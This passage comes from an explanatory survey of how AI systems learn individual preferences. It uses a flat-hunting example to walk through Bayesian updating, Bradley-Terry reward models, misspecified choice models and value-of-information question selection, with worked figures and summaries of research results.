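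Recent neural models use other people's data in a similar way. *One Adapts to Any* (2026) learns starting weights from many users so that a few answers are enough to adapt the model to a new user. In *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization*, Lee, Kweon and colleagues (2026) note that users in one common dataset averaged only 5.7 conversations each, which leaves little data for adapting to any one of them. Their system represents each user as a probability distribution that narrows as the user gives more answers. It compares this distribution with preference styles learned from all users and gives more weight to the closer styles. On three benchmarks, the system predicted preferences more accurately than rival methods, both for users in the training data and for new users.

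Data from other people may show which preferences vary from person to person without showing what a particular person prefers. *After Talking with 1,000 Personas* (2026) tested an assistant that offers help unprompted, and participants in its user studies rejected reasonable suggestions that came too early or too late. Data from other users could show that timing matters, but not when a particular user would welcome an interruption.

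### Priors from text

Databases of utilities exist for only a few kinds of decision. In a 2019 report with the same title as his talk, Drexler proposed using a much broader source, everything people have written or recorded about one another's behaviour. He quotes Russell as saying, "Almost everything ever written down is about people doing things", with other people having opinions about it. Drexler argued that developers could train an approval model on this material, which includes news, history, fiction, advice columns, legal codes, court records and moral philosophy.

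This material contains little about cases that nobody has had reason to write about. To fill the gaps, Drexler suggested a public challenge to "fool the AI". Participants would invent situations in which the model wrongly predicts approval or disapproval, and developers would train it on its mistakes. This would direct human effort to the situations that the model predicts badly, at least those that participants can think of.

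Drexler saw an approval model as a source of common-sense defaults and limits, and as a prior for interpreting requests for new kinds of tasks. He did not expect it to replace instructions or personal preferences. For example, a request to find Ana a flat quickly does not mention forging a reference from her last landlord, but a general model of disapproval could rule that out without a specific rule against it. He thought it easier to predict whether people would be concerned about an action than whether they would approve of it. When the model predicts concern and approval is uncertain, there is a reason to consult someone.

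How good such a model has to be depends on the task. In Drexler's view, the standards for a self-driving car may be fairly simple, while those for plans with broad effects on society may be intractable. A model for wide use has to represent people's disagreements about what is acceptable, as well as their approval or disapproval of one another's preferences. Text is also biased, since people write more about scandals than about ordinary decency, and a novel may present a thief sympathetically. The model has to learn from a mixture of such sources what people would think of a real theft.

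Drexler points out that predicting whether people would approve of an event is different from predicting the event. Suppose an assistant plans to book viewings of 30 flats for Ana, and the model predicts that people would find this helpful. People would disapprove if the bookings crashed a small agency's website, but the plan didn't mention a crash. The model can reject a plan for its harmful consequences only if someone has predicted them, however accurately it predicts approval.

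### Where the predictions break down

A missing attribute causes more trouble than a gap in the model's data. Suppose Ana cannot bear street noise, the flats near the station are mostly noisy, and the assistant's model includes only commute and size. When she turns down three noisy flats near the station, the model infers that she cares little about her commute and ranks a quiet flat by the station too low. More answers of the same kind make the model more confident in this wrong inference.

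A model that includes the right attribute may still fail to learn how much a person cares about it. In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) describe someone who shows a robot how to carry a coffee cup across a table. She concentrates on keeping the cup upright, so it passes at varying distances from a laptop. The robot cannot tell whether she does not care about the laptop or was too focused on the cup to show that she does. In their model, the probability of a movement depends on each feature only through the product βθ, where θ is how much the feature matters to her and β is how consistently she attended to it. If β is close to zero, the demonstrations look the same whatever θ is.

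A model with grouped attributes can still miss interactions, because the groups cover only those that the designer expected or the data revealed. A neural network can in principle represent any interaction, but it has to learn it from examples.

Finally, an outcome may be unlike anything in the data, and every one of these models will still score it. An additive model of flats would score the half-rent flat that comes with an elderly father to look after, considering only its rent, size and location. *Rewarding DINO* (2026) shows how suddenly a neural model can fail. Its network scores a robot's progress on a task described in words. Rewording the descriptions lowered its accuracy at picking the better of two states by only 0.002. But when the researchers trained it on opening a drawer and tested it on closing one, accuracy fell from 0.93 to 0.51, about the same as guessing. It did better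 on skilled movements than on random ones. These scores measure progress on a robot task, not human preferences, but opening and closing a drawer seem similar to a person.

Reward models for chatbots also have trouble with less common preferences. *RMGAP* (2026) takes several answers in different styles and has a language model write, for each one, a request that calls for its style. The reward model should give the highest score to the answer that fits the request. Accuracy for six reward models ranged from 54% to 70% on pairs of answers, where guessing would give 50%. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) studied large models trained on preference labels from weaker ones. Some did well on data like their training set but failed on other preference datasets. Keeping the model's internal representation closer to its original form improved transfer, which suggests that training had partly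 overwritten features useful elsewhere.

### Letting people correct the model

One fix is to let the user add the missing feature. In *Coactive Critiquing* (2017), Teso, Dragone and Passerini describe a program that proposes an option, such as a holiday route, and lets the user change it into one she likes better. After each change, the program checks whether any set of weights on its current features would rank each of her improved versions above the original it replaced. If none would, the program asks her why she made the latest change. Her reason, perhaps that she prefers indoor activities in winter, becomes a new feature with a starting weight of zero. In this example, the new feature also adds an interaction between season and activity.

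They also prove a limit on the average utility loss after *T* rounds:

average loss ≤ 2*R*‖*w*\*‖ / (α√*T*) + (1/(α*T*)) Σ(ξₜ + ηₜ)

*R* is the upper limit on the size of the feature values, *w*\* is the user's true weights, and α measures how much of the possible improvement she makes in each round. The first part shrinks as the rounds go on. In the sum, ξₜ comes from her mistakes, and ηₜ is the part of the improvement in round *t* that comes from features the program does not have. If ηₜ stays large, the guarantee stays weak however many rounds she completes.

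In an artificial test with 50 relevant features and 20 simulated users, the program started with two features. After 41 rounds it had learned about 30, and its median loss was zero. A version that started with all 50 reached zero in 11 rounds, while versions limited to a fixed 80% or fewer never did. On a harder trip-planning task, the program ended with about 27 of 92 possible added features and performed nearly as well as a version that started with 60% of the features. The simulated users could always give a relevant reason, though not always the best one, whereas real people may not know why they prefer something. The check also works only when answers conflict. If Ana has compared only quiet flats, her answers can't show that the program is missing noise as a feature.

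Merker and colleagues instead detect neglected features by measuring how much each one varies across demonstrations, since people usually keep a feature within a narrow range if they are attending to it. Their robot compares this variation with simulations in which a controller either pursued or ignored the feature, and a language model supplies a prior about which features are likely to matter. The robot then tells the user, for example, "I am uncertain about how to handle distance to the laptop", and asks for more demonstrations. In simulation and in a user study with a real robot arm, these targeted requests recovered people's preferences significantly better than random requests or passive data collection. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) applies the same detection to comparisons, using it to correct the prior and to draw the person's attention to the neglected features. Both methods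 need a list of candidate features, so they cannot find a feature that the designer never thought of.

People may find it easier to correct a model than to describe themselves from scratch. In the experiments on dilemmas and films, Wojtowicz and colleagues showed some participants three inferences in words after each choice. One group could keep or remove each inference, and another could adjust it on a five-level scale from "skip" to "love". They compared the corrected models with models that used the same ten dimensions but learned only from the choices. For dilemmas, accuracy rose by 4.5 percentage points with keep-or-remove and by 2.3 with the scale. For films, the scale added 2.6 points, while keep-or-remove made no significant difference (−0.7). The corrections helped most when the model had seen few choices.

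In the film study, participants in the keep-or-remove group clearly preferred the summary of their tastes that used their corrections, and rated its prediction as more accurate, although it was no better at predicting their choices. Perhaps the corrected summary described the viewer they would like to be. Whatever the reason, a user's agreement with a description of her preferences is weak evidence that the description will predict her choices.

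Sometimes a user names the right attribute, but too vaguely for a program to compute it. A teacher who wants "original" essays may mean new ideas, an unusual style or an unexpected structure. *Let Me Clarify* (Holter, Sevastjanova and colleagues, 2026) calls a description soft if it allows many valid interpretations. In a study with 62 people and 50 descriptions of essays, descriptions that participants rated softer also drew more distinct interpretations (rank correlation 0.73). The paper's system, AttriFy, estimates softness by generating ten possible readings of a description and measuring how much they differ. If they differ widely, it asks the user a question. Otherwise, it writes a short program that scores every essay on the attribute. The user can read a description of the program and accept it, reject it or ask for changes.

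They then had 32 people use both AttriFy and an ordinary chatbot that wrote programs at every step. Questionnaires showed no significant difference in how well people felt they could express what they meant. For a similar task, 12 would choose AttriFy and 16 the chatbot. With AttriFy, people accepted fewer attributes (7.8 on average, against 10.2) and had fewer near-duplicates (0.8, against 2.1). But clarification made descriptions softer almost as often as it made them more precise. The programs, pooled from both tools, were often crude. When the researchers ran them on 200 essays, 63% of the programs relied on fixed lists of words, and 38% gave more than half the essays a score of zero.

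## How an answer updates the model

Suppose Ana's assistant is still at 50/50 between commute-first and space-first. It asks her to choose between Flat A, which is small and near work, and Flat B, which is large and further out, and she picks A. A commute-first tenant would usually pick A, but a space-first tenant might too, if she misread an advert or clicked in a hurry. How far the assistant should move towards "commute-first" depends on how often people make such mistakes.

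### How reliable one answer is

A choice model states how likely a person is to give each answer, given her preferences. Most reward models for chatbots use the Bradley-Terry model, which RLHF Book's *Lecture 8* dates to 1952:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−*b*(*u*(A) − *u*(B))))

Here exp(*x*) is the number *e* (about 2.718) raised to the power *x*, and *b* measures how reliable Ana's answers are. If *b* is zero, she is equally likely to pick either flat. If *b* is very large, she almost always picks the flat with the higher utility. In between, she makes most of her mistakes when the two flats are almost equally good, which fits what Chajewska and colleagues reported about people's errors.

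Suppose *b* is 2.75. For a commute-first Ana, A has utility 1.0 and B has 0.2, so the gap is 0.8 and she picks A with probability 1/(1 + exp(−2.2)), or 90%. For a space-first Ana, the gap is −0.8 and she picks A with probability 10%. Bayes' rule multiplies each hypothesis's prior by the probability of the answer under that hypothesis, then rescales the results to add up to one.

| Hypothesis | Prior | Chance of picking A | Prior × chance | Posterior |
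|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commute-first | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.9 |
| Space-first | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.1 |

One answer has raised the probability that Ana is commute-first from 0.5 to 0.9. Flat A's expected utility rises from 0.60 to 0.92, while the compromise, Flat C, stays at 0.70, so the assistant should now pick A.

If the alternative had been C, picking A would have been weaker evidence. A commute-first Ana prefers A to C by only 0.3, so she would pick A 70% of the time, and a space-first Ana would pick A by mistake 20% of the time. The probability that she is commute-first would have risen to only 0.78.

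The formula depends on *b* and the utilities only through their product, so doubling every utility and halving *b* would leave all the probabilities the same. A reliability of 2.75 therefore means something only on a fixed scale, such as the one on which 0 is no flat and 1 is a tenant's favourite. A cruder choice model avoids this issue by assuming that a person picks the better option with the same fixed probability however close the two are. Wilde, Kulić and Smith (2020) use such a model in *Active Preference Learning using Maximum Regret*, where they ask people to choose between paths for a robot.

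### A probability for each hypothesis

An assistant that uses Bayes' rule has to store only one probability per hypothesis. If the errors in the answers are independent of one another, the order of the answers doesn't affect the result. The rule also works with evidence other than choices. In *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context* (2022), a flight-booking program applies it to what the user says, using a model of how likely someone with given preferences is to say it.

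Bayes' rule cannot give any probability to a hypothesis that nobody listed, such as that Ana mainly wants quiet. The designer can add that hypothesis later, but calculating its probability requires the original answers, which an assistant that kept only the two old probabilities would no longer have.

Long lists of hypotheses also take a lot of computation. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) studies a task in which a user cares about a flight's departure time, duration, number of stops and price, and each feature has one of five possible weights. That gives up to 625 combinations, and ten features would give almost 10 million. The paper's Bayesian program reduces this computation by keeping a separate set of probabilities for each feature, but it loses connections between features. For example,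 an answer might show that a user cares about price or duration without showing which, and separate probabilities cannot represent that.

### Training a reward model on comparisons

A neural reward model has far too many weights for anyone to list hypotheses about all of them. Developers usually keep a single setting of the weights and adjust it to fit people's comparisons. As Lambert explains, they look for the weights that make the recorded choices as probable as possible. When someone has chosen one answer and rejected another, the loss (the quantity that training reduces) is

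loss = −log σ(*r*(chosen) − *r*(rejected)), where σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + exp(−*z*))

*r* is the model's score for an answer, and σ is the Bradley-Terry formula again, with *b* absorbed into the scores. If the two answers have equal scores, σ is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. If the chosen answer scores 2.2 higher, the loss falls to 0.11, and if it scores 2.2 lower, the loss is 2.30.

Training changes the weights in the direction that reduces this loss fastest. Raising the chosen answer's score relative to the rejected answer's reduces the loss at a rate equal to the probability the model gave to the rejected answer. That probability is 0.5 when the scores are equal, 0.1 when the chosen answer's score is 2.2 higher, and 0.9 when it is 2.2 lower. The choices the model rated least likely therefore change it most, including any the person made by mistake. The same weights produce every answer's score, so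 each change also affects the scores of answers that nobody has compared.

The trained weights do not record how much evidence supports a score. A prediction of 50% might mean that people are indifferent between two answers, or that the training data contained nothing like them. The Bayesian assistant can distinguish these cases. Before Ana answers, it gives her a 50% chance of picking A over B. After she picks A, it gives a probability of 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82 that she would pick it again. If it had started with a probability of 1 that she was indifferent, its prediction would still be 50%.

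The scores also have no natural zero, because adding 10 to all of them leaves every difference unchanged. A high score shows that the model ranks an answer above others, but not that the answer is good enough to use. Developers usually train on the comparisons only once, because repeated passes can fit the model to quirks of that dataset.

### A written profile or a steering direction

A language model can use what it learns about a user without any change to its weights. After Ana picks A, an assistant might write "prefers a short commute to extra space" in a file and read it before its next recommendation. *Learning Preference Adaptation for Large Language Model Personalization via Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) starts with an instruction to rewrite a user's profile into "concise, stable preference rules". The system then compares predictions from the old and new profiles, and records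 whether each prediction improved and how many words the rewrite saved.

Ana can read such a profile and correct it, and her assistant can pass it on to a different language model. But the sentence about her commute does not record that it came from a single answer with a one-in-ten chance of being misleading. The rewriting may also drop a detail that matters later.

*Personalized RewardBench* (2026) reports that reward models performed worse with users' raw histories than with no profile. Because old requests do not directly show what a user wants from the current one, the benchmark adds a step in which another model first infers likely criteria from the history.

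How well a language model uses such evidence depends on its training. Tsvilodub and colleagues compared two versions of Google's Gemma-2 9B on their flight task. In each of five rounds, the model recommended one of three flights and was then told which one the user wanted. They trained one version on the recommendations of a program that applies Bayes' rule, and the other on the users' true choices. On new conversations, the version trained on the program's recommendations matched the program 84% of the time and the other version 69%, while the original model did little better than guessing.

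Correct answers make worse training data than the program's recommendations, probably because the user's true choice in an early round depends on weights that nobody could yet know, whereas the recommendation is the best guess from the evidence so far. However, the scores measure agreement with the program, not success in predicting the user. The users were also simulated, with fixed weights, and made no mistakes except in tests with added noise.

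Another method stores the user's preferences as a direction in the model's internal activity. Wang, Lizhanhao and colleagues (2026), in *UPSHIFT*, start from conversations in which a user asks for revisions, such as "make it shorter". For each conversation *s*, they take the list of numbers that represents the model's first reply, *h*₀, and subtract it from the list for a reply after the user's feedback, *h*₁. They average these differences over the user's *S* conversations:

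*v* = (1/*S*) Σ (*h*₁ − *h*₀)

When the user asks something new, the system adds a small multiple of *v* to the model's activity as it writes. Revisions specific to one conversation should mostly cancel out in the average, leaving what the user asks for repeatedly.

In tests with 40 simulated users and new topics, a language model played the user and judged the replies. The best version of the method raised an 8-billion-parameter model's Elo rating from 1364 to 1605. Elo ratings use the same kind of formula as Bradley-Terry, and with a gap of that size, the improved model would be expected to win about 80% of comparisons with the original.

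Much of that gain may have little to do with the individual user. For five users, the researchers also tried directions taken from other people, and each user's own direction did better by only 32 to 72 points on this model. Perhaps most of the direction encodes changes that nearly everyone asks for.

A single direction also cannot represent a preference that depends on the situation. If Ana wants short messages about viewings and long ones about contracts, her requests conflict, and averaging them loses both preferences. She cannot read the direction to find the problem, and the developer may have to estimate it again whenever the underlying model changes.

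### When the choice model is wrong

The 90% reliability in Ana's example was an assumption. If she picks A over B twice, an assistant that treats each answer as 90% reliable calculates the probability that she is commute-first as 0.81/(0.81 + 0.01), or 0.99. If her answers are only 70% reliable, the correct probability is 0.49/(0.49 + 0.09), or 0.84.

Both figures lead the assistant to choose Flat A, since A is better than the compromise whenever the probability is above 0.625. The mistake matters more when the assistant decides whether to ask again. If Ana is space-first, she loses 0.8 in utility when the assistant chooses A. The assistant estimates the expected loss at about 0.01, but it is about 0.12. If its rule is to stop asking once the expected loss is below 0.05, it would stop after two matching answers, although it should wait for four.

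Repeating some questions is one way to check how reliable a person's answers are. Someone whose answers are 90% reliable would give the same answer both times in 82% of cases, and someone at 70% in only 58%. This works only if she answers afresh rather than from memory.

Repeating a question also doesn't reveal errors that share a cause. If the advert for Flat A understates the commute, Ana may pick it every time for the same bad reason. Her second answer should then leave the probability unchanged. Lambert points out that reward modelling assumes labels are independent even when one person labels many examples in a row and her preferences shift as she goes.

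Fitting *b* to each person is better than using a default, but it cannot always account for systematic errors. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) found this by comparing a default *b* of 1, a fitted *b* and a correct model of the simulated person's bias. When the simulated person was too optimistic, the best *b* also varied more with what they wanted, so a value fitted on one task was less likely to suit the next.

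*Human irrationality* (2021) gives an example of a misleading systematic error. A short-sighted person in a simple grid world walks to a nearby reward because she cannot see a better one further away. A system that assumes she can see both concludes that the nearby reward is worth almost as much to her. In these simulations, wrongly assuming that people make only random errors did far more harm than differences in the kind of irrationality. A predictable bias can even help the system learn what people prefer, if the system knows about the bias.

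*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) shows that a small error in the choice model can cause a large error in the inferred reward function. For any dataset of continuous actions, the paper constructs a person who behaves almost exactly as the system assumes but whose true reward function is far from the one it infers. The construction is contrived, because this person departs from the assumed behaviour precisely at the actions in the dataset.

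They also prove that the error stays under control for better-behaved people:

expected squared error in the reward weights ≤ (2/*c*) × average error in the choice model

The average error measures how far the predicted probabilities differ from the true ones, and *c* describes how sharply the person's behaviour depends on her reward function. The result requires, roughly, that once an increase in a reward has made an action less attractive, further increases never make it more attractive. Some simple navigation problems break this condition, but many natural biases satisfy it. In experiments on grid worlds and a moon-landing game, including one with real human demonstrations, small errors in the choice model did not produce large errors in the inferred rewards.

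A model with the wrong weights can still choose the right action. Wilde and colleagues drew 3,000 random sets of weights for a self-driving car and found that the resulting paths fell into a few groups of similar quality. In their simulations, the robot learned well even though users made more mistakes on close comparisons, while the fixed-error model assumes the same error rate for every comparison. The reliability of answers therefore needs the most care where it affects a decision, such as whether to stop asking questions.

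### Judging results or judging decisions

A choice model also has to specify which quantity people compare. The quantity is fairly clear for flats, but less so for clips of a robot or a car in action. Most systems assume that people add up the reward collected during each clip and tend to prefer the larger total.

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, describe two clips of a speeding car. In one, it heads for a brick wall and the clip ends just before the crash. In the other, it escapes a crash with only a scrape. The first clip has the higher total, because the scrape costs something and the crash has not happened yet, but most people would probably prefer the second. The researchers propose that people judge how far the behaviour falls short of the best available. When actions have predictable results, this shortfall, which they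 call regret, is

regret = *V*(start) − (reward collected + *V*(end))

where *V* is the most reward the car could still collect from a given position. The car heading for the wall loses a great deal of *V*, so its regret is high.

Researchers compared two models of human preferences, one based on total reward and one based on regret, using people's preferences between clips of a delivery van on a grid. The van earned money by reaching its destination and lost money by hitting a sheep. After removing participants who had not understood the task, the researchers had 1,812 preferences from 50 people. The regret model predicted preferences left out of the fitting better, with an average loss of 0.57, compared with 0.62 for total reward and 0.69 for guessing. These losses mean that the regret model gave people's actual answers a typical probability of 57% and the total reward model 54%, so both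 left much of people's behaviour unexplained. Reward functions learned under the regret model led to near-optimal driving more often when there were few preferences to learn from, but both models produced near-optimal driving with larger datasets.

Under the total-reward model, there are also some reward functions that no amount of data can tell apart, even though they lead to different behaviour. Suppose a robot loses one point for every step until it reaches a goal. Adding two points to every step would turn each loss into a gain, and the robot would do best never to reach the goal. But the change adds the same amount to any two clips of equal length, so people who compared totals would give the same answers as before. Under the regret model their answers would differ, because the best behaviour has changed.

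The regret model assumes that people recognise good behaviour when they see it. Knox and colleagues deliberately made the best route hard to find, and their model still performed better than the alternative, but a delivery van's route is easier to judge than a surgeon's work. When luck is involved, people may also judge the result instead of the decision, and prefer a clip in which someone buys a lottery ticket and wins.

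### Separating preferences from mistakes

If no choice model is quite right, it seems natural to learn people's errors from behaviour as well. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that behaviour alone is not enough for this. They describe a person as a reward function, which represents what she wants, and a planner, which turns what she wants into actions, mistakes included. Even if a system knew what Ana would do in every possible situation, several pairs would fit perfectly:

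- She wants roughly what she appears to want, and makes ordinary human mistakes in pursuing it.
- She wants nothing, and her planner produces the same actions whatever the reward function is.
- She wants to perform exactly the actions she performs, and never makes a mistake.
- She wants the opposite of what she appears to want, and fails at it systematically.

The Bradley-Terry formula contains a small version of this problem. Changing *b* from 2.75 to −2.75 and swapping the utilities of A and B leaves every probability the same. Designers rule this out by requiring *b* to be positive, so they assume that people tend to choose what they prefer.

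Scientists often choose the simplest of several explanations that fit equally well. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Any explanation that fits contains enough information to produce Ana's behaviour, so it cannot be much shorter than the shortest description of that behaviour. The explanations in which she wants nothing or never makes a mistake add almost nothing to that description, so they are among the shortest possible. The explanation in which she wants the opposite adds only two minus signs to the sensible one, so it is about equally long.

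They argue that the sensible explanation is longer than the shortest ones because it has to specify which mistakes Ana makes and how large they are. For example, irrelevant numbers, such as the last digits of a social security number, can change what people will pay for something, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. The argument is informal, and it assumes a reasonable programming language, since the length of a program depends on the language. But whether or not the argument holds, the opposite-preference explanation is a problem, because a system that adopted it would work to give Ana what she least wants.

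People infer one another's preferences every day and often agree about them. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people share "normative assumptions" about what others probably want and what counts as a mistake, and that a system needs some too. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) tests a few such assumptions. One is that a person plans in the same way on similar tasks. The paper combines this with either the assumption that she is close to optimal or the assumption that the system already knows what she wants on some tasks. If the system knows her goals on some tasks, it can learn her typical mistakes there and then allow for them on other tasks.

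In their tests with simulated people, learning the biases sometimes worked better than assuming the wrong ones, but their neural network modelled planning so inaccurately that its errors outweighed the benefit. They suggested combining data with what psychologists already know about people's biases. A more accurate network might make learning the biases worthwhile, but it would still require assumptions from a source other than the behaviour.

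A system can also combine several kinds of evidence. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) treats comparisons, corrections and demonstrations as choices from a set of options, so that Bayes' rule can combine them. A person's choice of which kind of feedback to give then also becomes evidence. Armstrong and Mindermann's result still applies, since speaking is behaviour too and a statement can be mistaken or insincere. But different kinds of evidence tend to mislead for different reasons, so one can help expose errors in another.

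Ana said that a short commute matters most, yet on both of her last moves she chose a larger, more distant flat. Suppose the assistant starts again from 50/50 and treats her statement and each move as 90% reliable. The probability that she is commute-first is then 0.1. If it instead treats each move as only 60% reliable, because she may have had little choice, the probability is 0.8. The assistant needs evidence beyond the moves to choose between these reliability figures. Old rental listings might help, since they would show what she could have afforded near work.

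## Choosing the next question and when to stop

Ana's assistant could ask about her last two moves, her daily routine or any pair of flats on the market. Each question takes some of her time, and many of the answers would not change which flat the assistant recommends. It therefore needs a way to find the questions worth asking and to tell when none are left.

### What an answer is worth

The value of information of a question is the expected improvement in the system's decision if it asks the question first. For a question *q*,

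VOI(*q*) = Σ Pr(*r*) · max EU(*d* | *r*) − max EU(*d*)

The sum is over every possible answer *r*, and each maximum is over every available decision *d*. EU(*d* | *r*) is the expected utility of *d* after the system has updated on *r*.

Suppose the assistant is back at 50/50 and Ana's choices between A and B are 90% reliable. If it decides now, it picks the compromise, Flat C, with an expected utility of 0.70. If it first asks "A or B?", it picks whichever she chooses, with an expected utility of 0.92. The question is therefore worth 0.92 − 0.70 = 0.22.

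Asking "A or C?" is worth only about 0.10, because a mistake is more likely when the flats are closer in utility. She would pick A 45% of the time, and the assistant would then choose A, with an expected utility of 0.82. If she picked C, it would choose B, with an expected utility of 0.78, making the average 0.80.

Suppose Ana has said A once and the assistant considers asking "A or B?" again. If her errors are independent, she will repeat her answer with probability 0.82, which raises A's expected utility to 0.99. With probability 0.18 she will say B, so the two answers cancel out and the assistant goes back to C, which has an expected utility of 0.70. The expected utility after asking again is 0.82 × 0.99 + 0.18 × 0.70 = 0.938, so the second answer adds only 0.018. If the time and effort of answering each question lowers Ana's utility by 0.02, an assistant that judges questions one at a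 time asks once and stops.

A stopping rule based on expected utility loss can give a different result. After one answer, choosing A still has an expected loss of 0.08. An assistant that stops only when the expected loss is below 0.05 would ask again, even though a second answer would reduce the loss by less than a quarter on average.

An answer has value only if it could change the decision. After Ana has said A, asking "A or C?" has no value, because even if she picked C, the probability that she is commute-first would fall only to 0.77 and A would still be the best choice. The value of information can't be negative if the choice model is right, since the system can always keep its old decision, but an extra answer can make the decision worse if the model is wrong.

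### An interview for prenatal testing

Chajewska and colleagues built their algorithm for prenatal testing around this calculation. It repeats four steps:

1. Average each outcome's utility over the current probability distribution, and find the best strategy for those averages. A strategy says which test to have and whether to end the pregnancy after each possible result.
2. Estimate the expected utility loss from stopping now. The program draws many utility functions from the distribution, finds the best strategy for each and averages how far the current recommendation falls short. If the average is below a preset threshold, it stops.
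3. Otherwise, find the question with the highest value of information and ask it.
4. Update the distribution on the answer and return to the first step.

Each question is one step of a standard gamble, in which the woman chooses between a certain outcome and a lottery that gives the best outcome with probability *s*. If she prefers the certain outcome, the program concludes that the outcome's utility is above *s*. An ordinary interviewer keeps asking about the same outcome until the woman is indifferent, but the program can move to a different outcome after every answer.

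Because *s* can be any number between 0 and 1, there are infinitely many possible questions, but the program has to check only a few. If it varies the utility of one outcome and holds the others at their averages, the expected utility of each strategy plots as a straight line. The researchers prove that the most valuable *s* is always at a point where two of these lines cross. The two strategies are equally good there, and the answer helps to show which is better. For each outcome, the number of strategies that need checking is at most the number of nodes in the decision tree.

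They tested the algorithm on utility functions that an earlier study had collected from 51 pregnant women considering prenatal diagnosis. They used five-fold cross-validation, testing the algorithm on each fifth of the women with a prior built from the rest. They repeated the test for every possible age of the mother, because the risk of a chromosomal abnormality rises with age. The ranges below cover these ages.

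| | Looser threshold | Tighter threshold (0.02) |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of questions | 2.3–3.9 | 5.9–9.0 |
| Average utility loss | 0.01–0.04 | 0.001–0.015 |
| Largest utility loss | 0.28 | 0.087 |

No interview needed more than 16 questions, although the model has 108 outcomes. The algorithm usually overestimated the remaining loss, so it tended to ask more questions than necessary. Averaged over 20 questions, the probability offered was 0.21 away from the woman's point of indifference, which should make the questions easier to answer. But some recommendations were bad, which the averages don't show. A loss of 0.28 is more than a quarter of the distance between the best and worst outcomes, which is a lot for a woman deciding whether to risk a miscarriage.

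In the test, a few accurate answers were usually enough to choose a strategy, but a real interview might not go as well. The program looked up each answer in the stored data, so nobody misunderstood a question, got tired or contradicted herself. The algorithm also treats every answer as correct, so one mistake would permanently rule out the woman's true utility function. The researchers note that a second question in a row about the same outcome takes less effort than one about a different outcome, and suggest accounting for such differences when choosing the next question.

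The prior also treated the utilities of different outcomes as independent, because a sample of 51 women was too small to estimate how the utilities vary together. An answer about one outcome involving Down's syndrome therefore did not change the estimates for the others. A prior with reliable correlations might need fewer questions.

### Questions that pay off only in sequence

The algorithm values each question as if it were the last. Boutilier showed that this can stop a system from asking anything, even when a short series of questions would greatly improve its decision.

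In Boutilier's example, six outcomes form a circle. The person loves two neighbouring outcomes (utility about 0.95) and dislikes the other four (about 0.05), but the system does not know which two she loves. A seventh outcome is safe and has a utility of about 0.75. The system can choose the safe outcome for certain, or one of six gambles, each of which gives two neighbouring outcomes a 50% chance each.

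Without any answers, each gamble has an expected utility of 0.35, so the system should choose the safe outcome, which has a utility of 0.75. Suppose it asks about outcome 6 and learns that she loves it. The other one she loves must be outcome 5 or outcome 1. A gamble on 5 and 6 has a utility of 0.95 if she loves both and 0.50 if she loves only 6, for an average of 0.725. If she dislikes outcome 6, the best gamble has an expected utility of about 0.50. The safe outcome remains the best choice either way, so the question has no value on its own. The same is true of every other first question, so a system that looks only one step ahead stops without asking anything. Yet two or three answers would identify the pair and raise the expected utility to about 0.95, before subtracting 0.02 for each question.

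Boutilier's solution was to treat questioning as planning under uncertainty. The mathematical framework is called a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, in which a system acts without seeing the true state of the world. Here the hidden state is the person's utility function. The system's possible actions are to ask a question, which has a cost and gives a possibly mistaken answer, or to make a final decision, which ends the process. If *P* is the current set of probabilities and *P*ᵣ is the set after answer *r*, the value of being at *P* is

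V(*P*) = the larger of max EU(*d*, *P*) and max [ −*c*(*q*) + Σ Pr(*r*) · V(*P*ᵣ) ]

The first maximum is over decisions, the second is over questions, and *c*(*q*) is the cost of question *q*. This version omits Boutilier's discounting of later rewards. Because V appears on both sides, each question's value includes the value of any questions that might follow. The system stops asking when its best decision is worth at least as much as its best question.

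Planning ahead would also change what Ana's assistant does. The figure of 0.018 for a second question holds only if the assistant settles for Flat C when her answers conflict, but it could ask a third time. If "A or B?" is the only question and her errors are independent, the best plan is to keep asking until one flat is two answers ahead. This takes 2.4 questions on average and gives an expected utility of 0.94 after a deduction for each question, compared with 0.90 for asking once. In practice, the assistant would need to vary the flats it asks about, because Ana might remember her first answer and repeat it.

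Planning requires far more computation, since the system has to consider every sequence of questions and answers. Boutilier's program did most of this computation in advance, using an approximation of V. For a problem with four outcomes, the main stage of this preparation took about 3.3 hours on a computer of the time, after which the program could choose an action in hundredths of a second. But the approximation was rough, and the program often got stuck in loops or asked nonsensical questions. Sometimes it kept asking about an outcome after it had enough information to decide. All the tests were computed examples and involved no real people.

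### Better decisions or a better model

Many systems choose questions that teach them as much as possible about the person, whether or not the answers affect a decision. The usual measure is information gain, the expected fall in entropy:

IG(*q*) = H − Σ Pr(*r*) · H(*r*), where H = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*

H is the entropy of the system's probabilities *p* before the answer, and H(*r*) is their entropy after answer *r*. When the assistant is at 50/50 about Ana, the entropy is 1 bit. One answer to "A or B?" lowers it to 0.47 bits, so the information gain is 0.53 bits.

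Suppose the assistant is also unsure whether Ana prefers gas or electric cookers, and she can answer without error. Asking her would gain a full bit of information. But if all three flats have electric cookers, her answer cannot affect the decision, so the value of information is zero. Viappiani and Boutilier (2011) report in *Recommendation Sets and Choice Queries* that measures based on the decision often produce better questions than measures based on entropy.

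But calculating the value of information can take a lot of computation. In one of their experiments, finding the best question exactly took about half an hour with 187 options and two weeks with 506. They found a shortcut for questions of the form "Which of these do you like best?" If people answer without error, the best shortlist to recommend to someone is also the best set of options to ask her about. Their program starts with any shortlist and replaces each option with the best recommendation for someone who picked that option from the list. It repeats this until the list stops changing.

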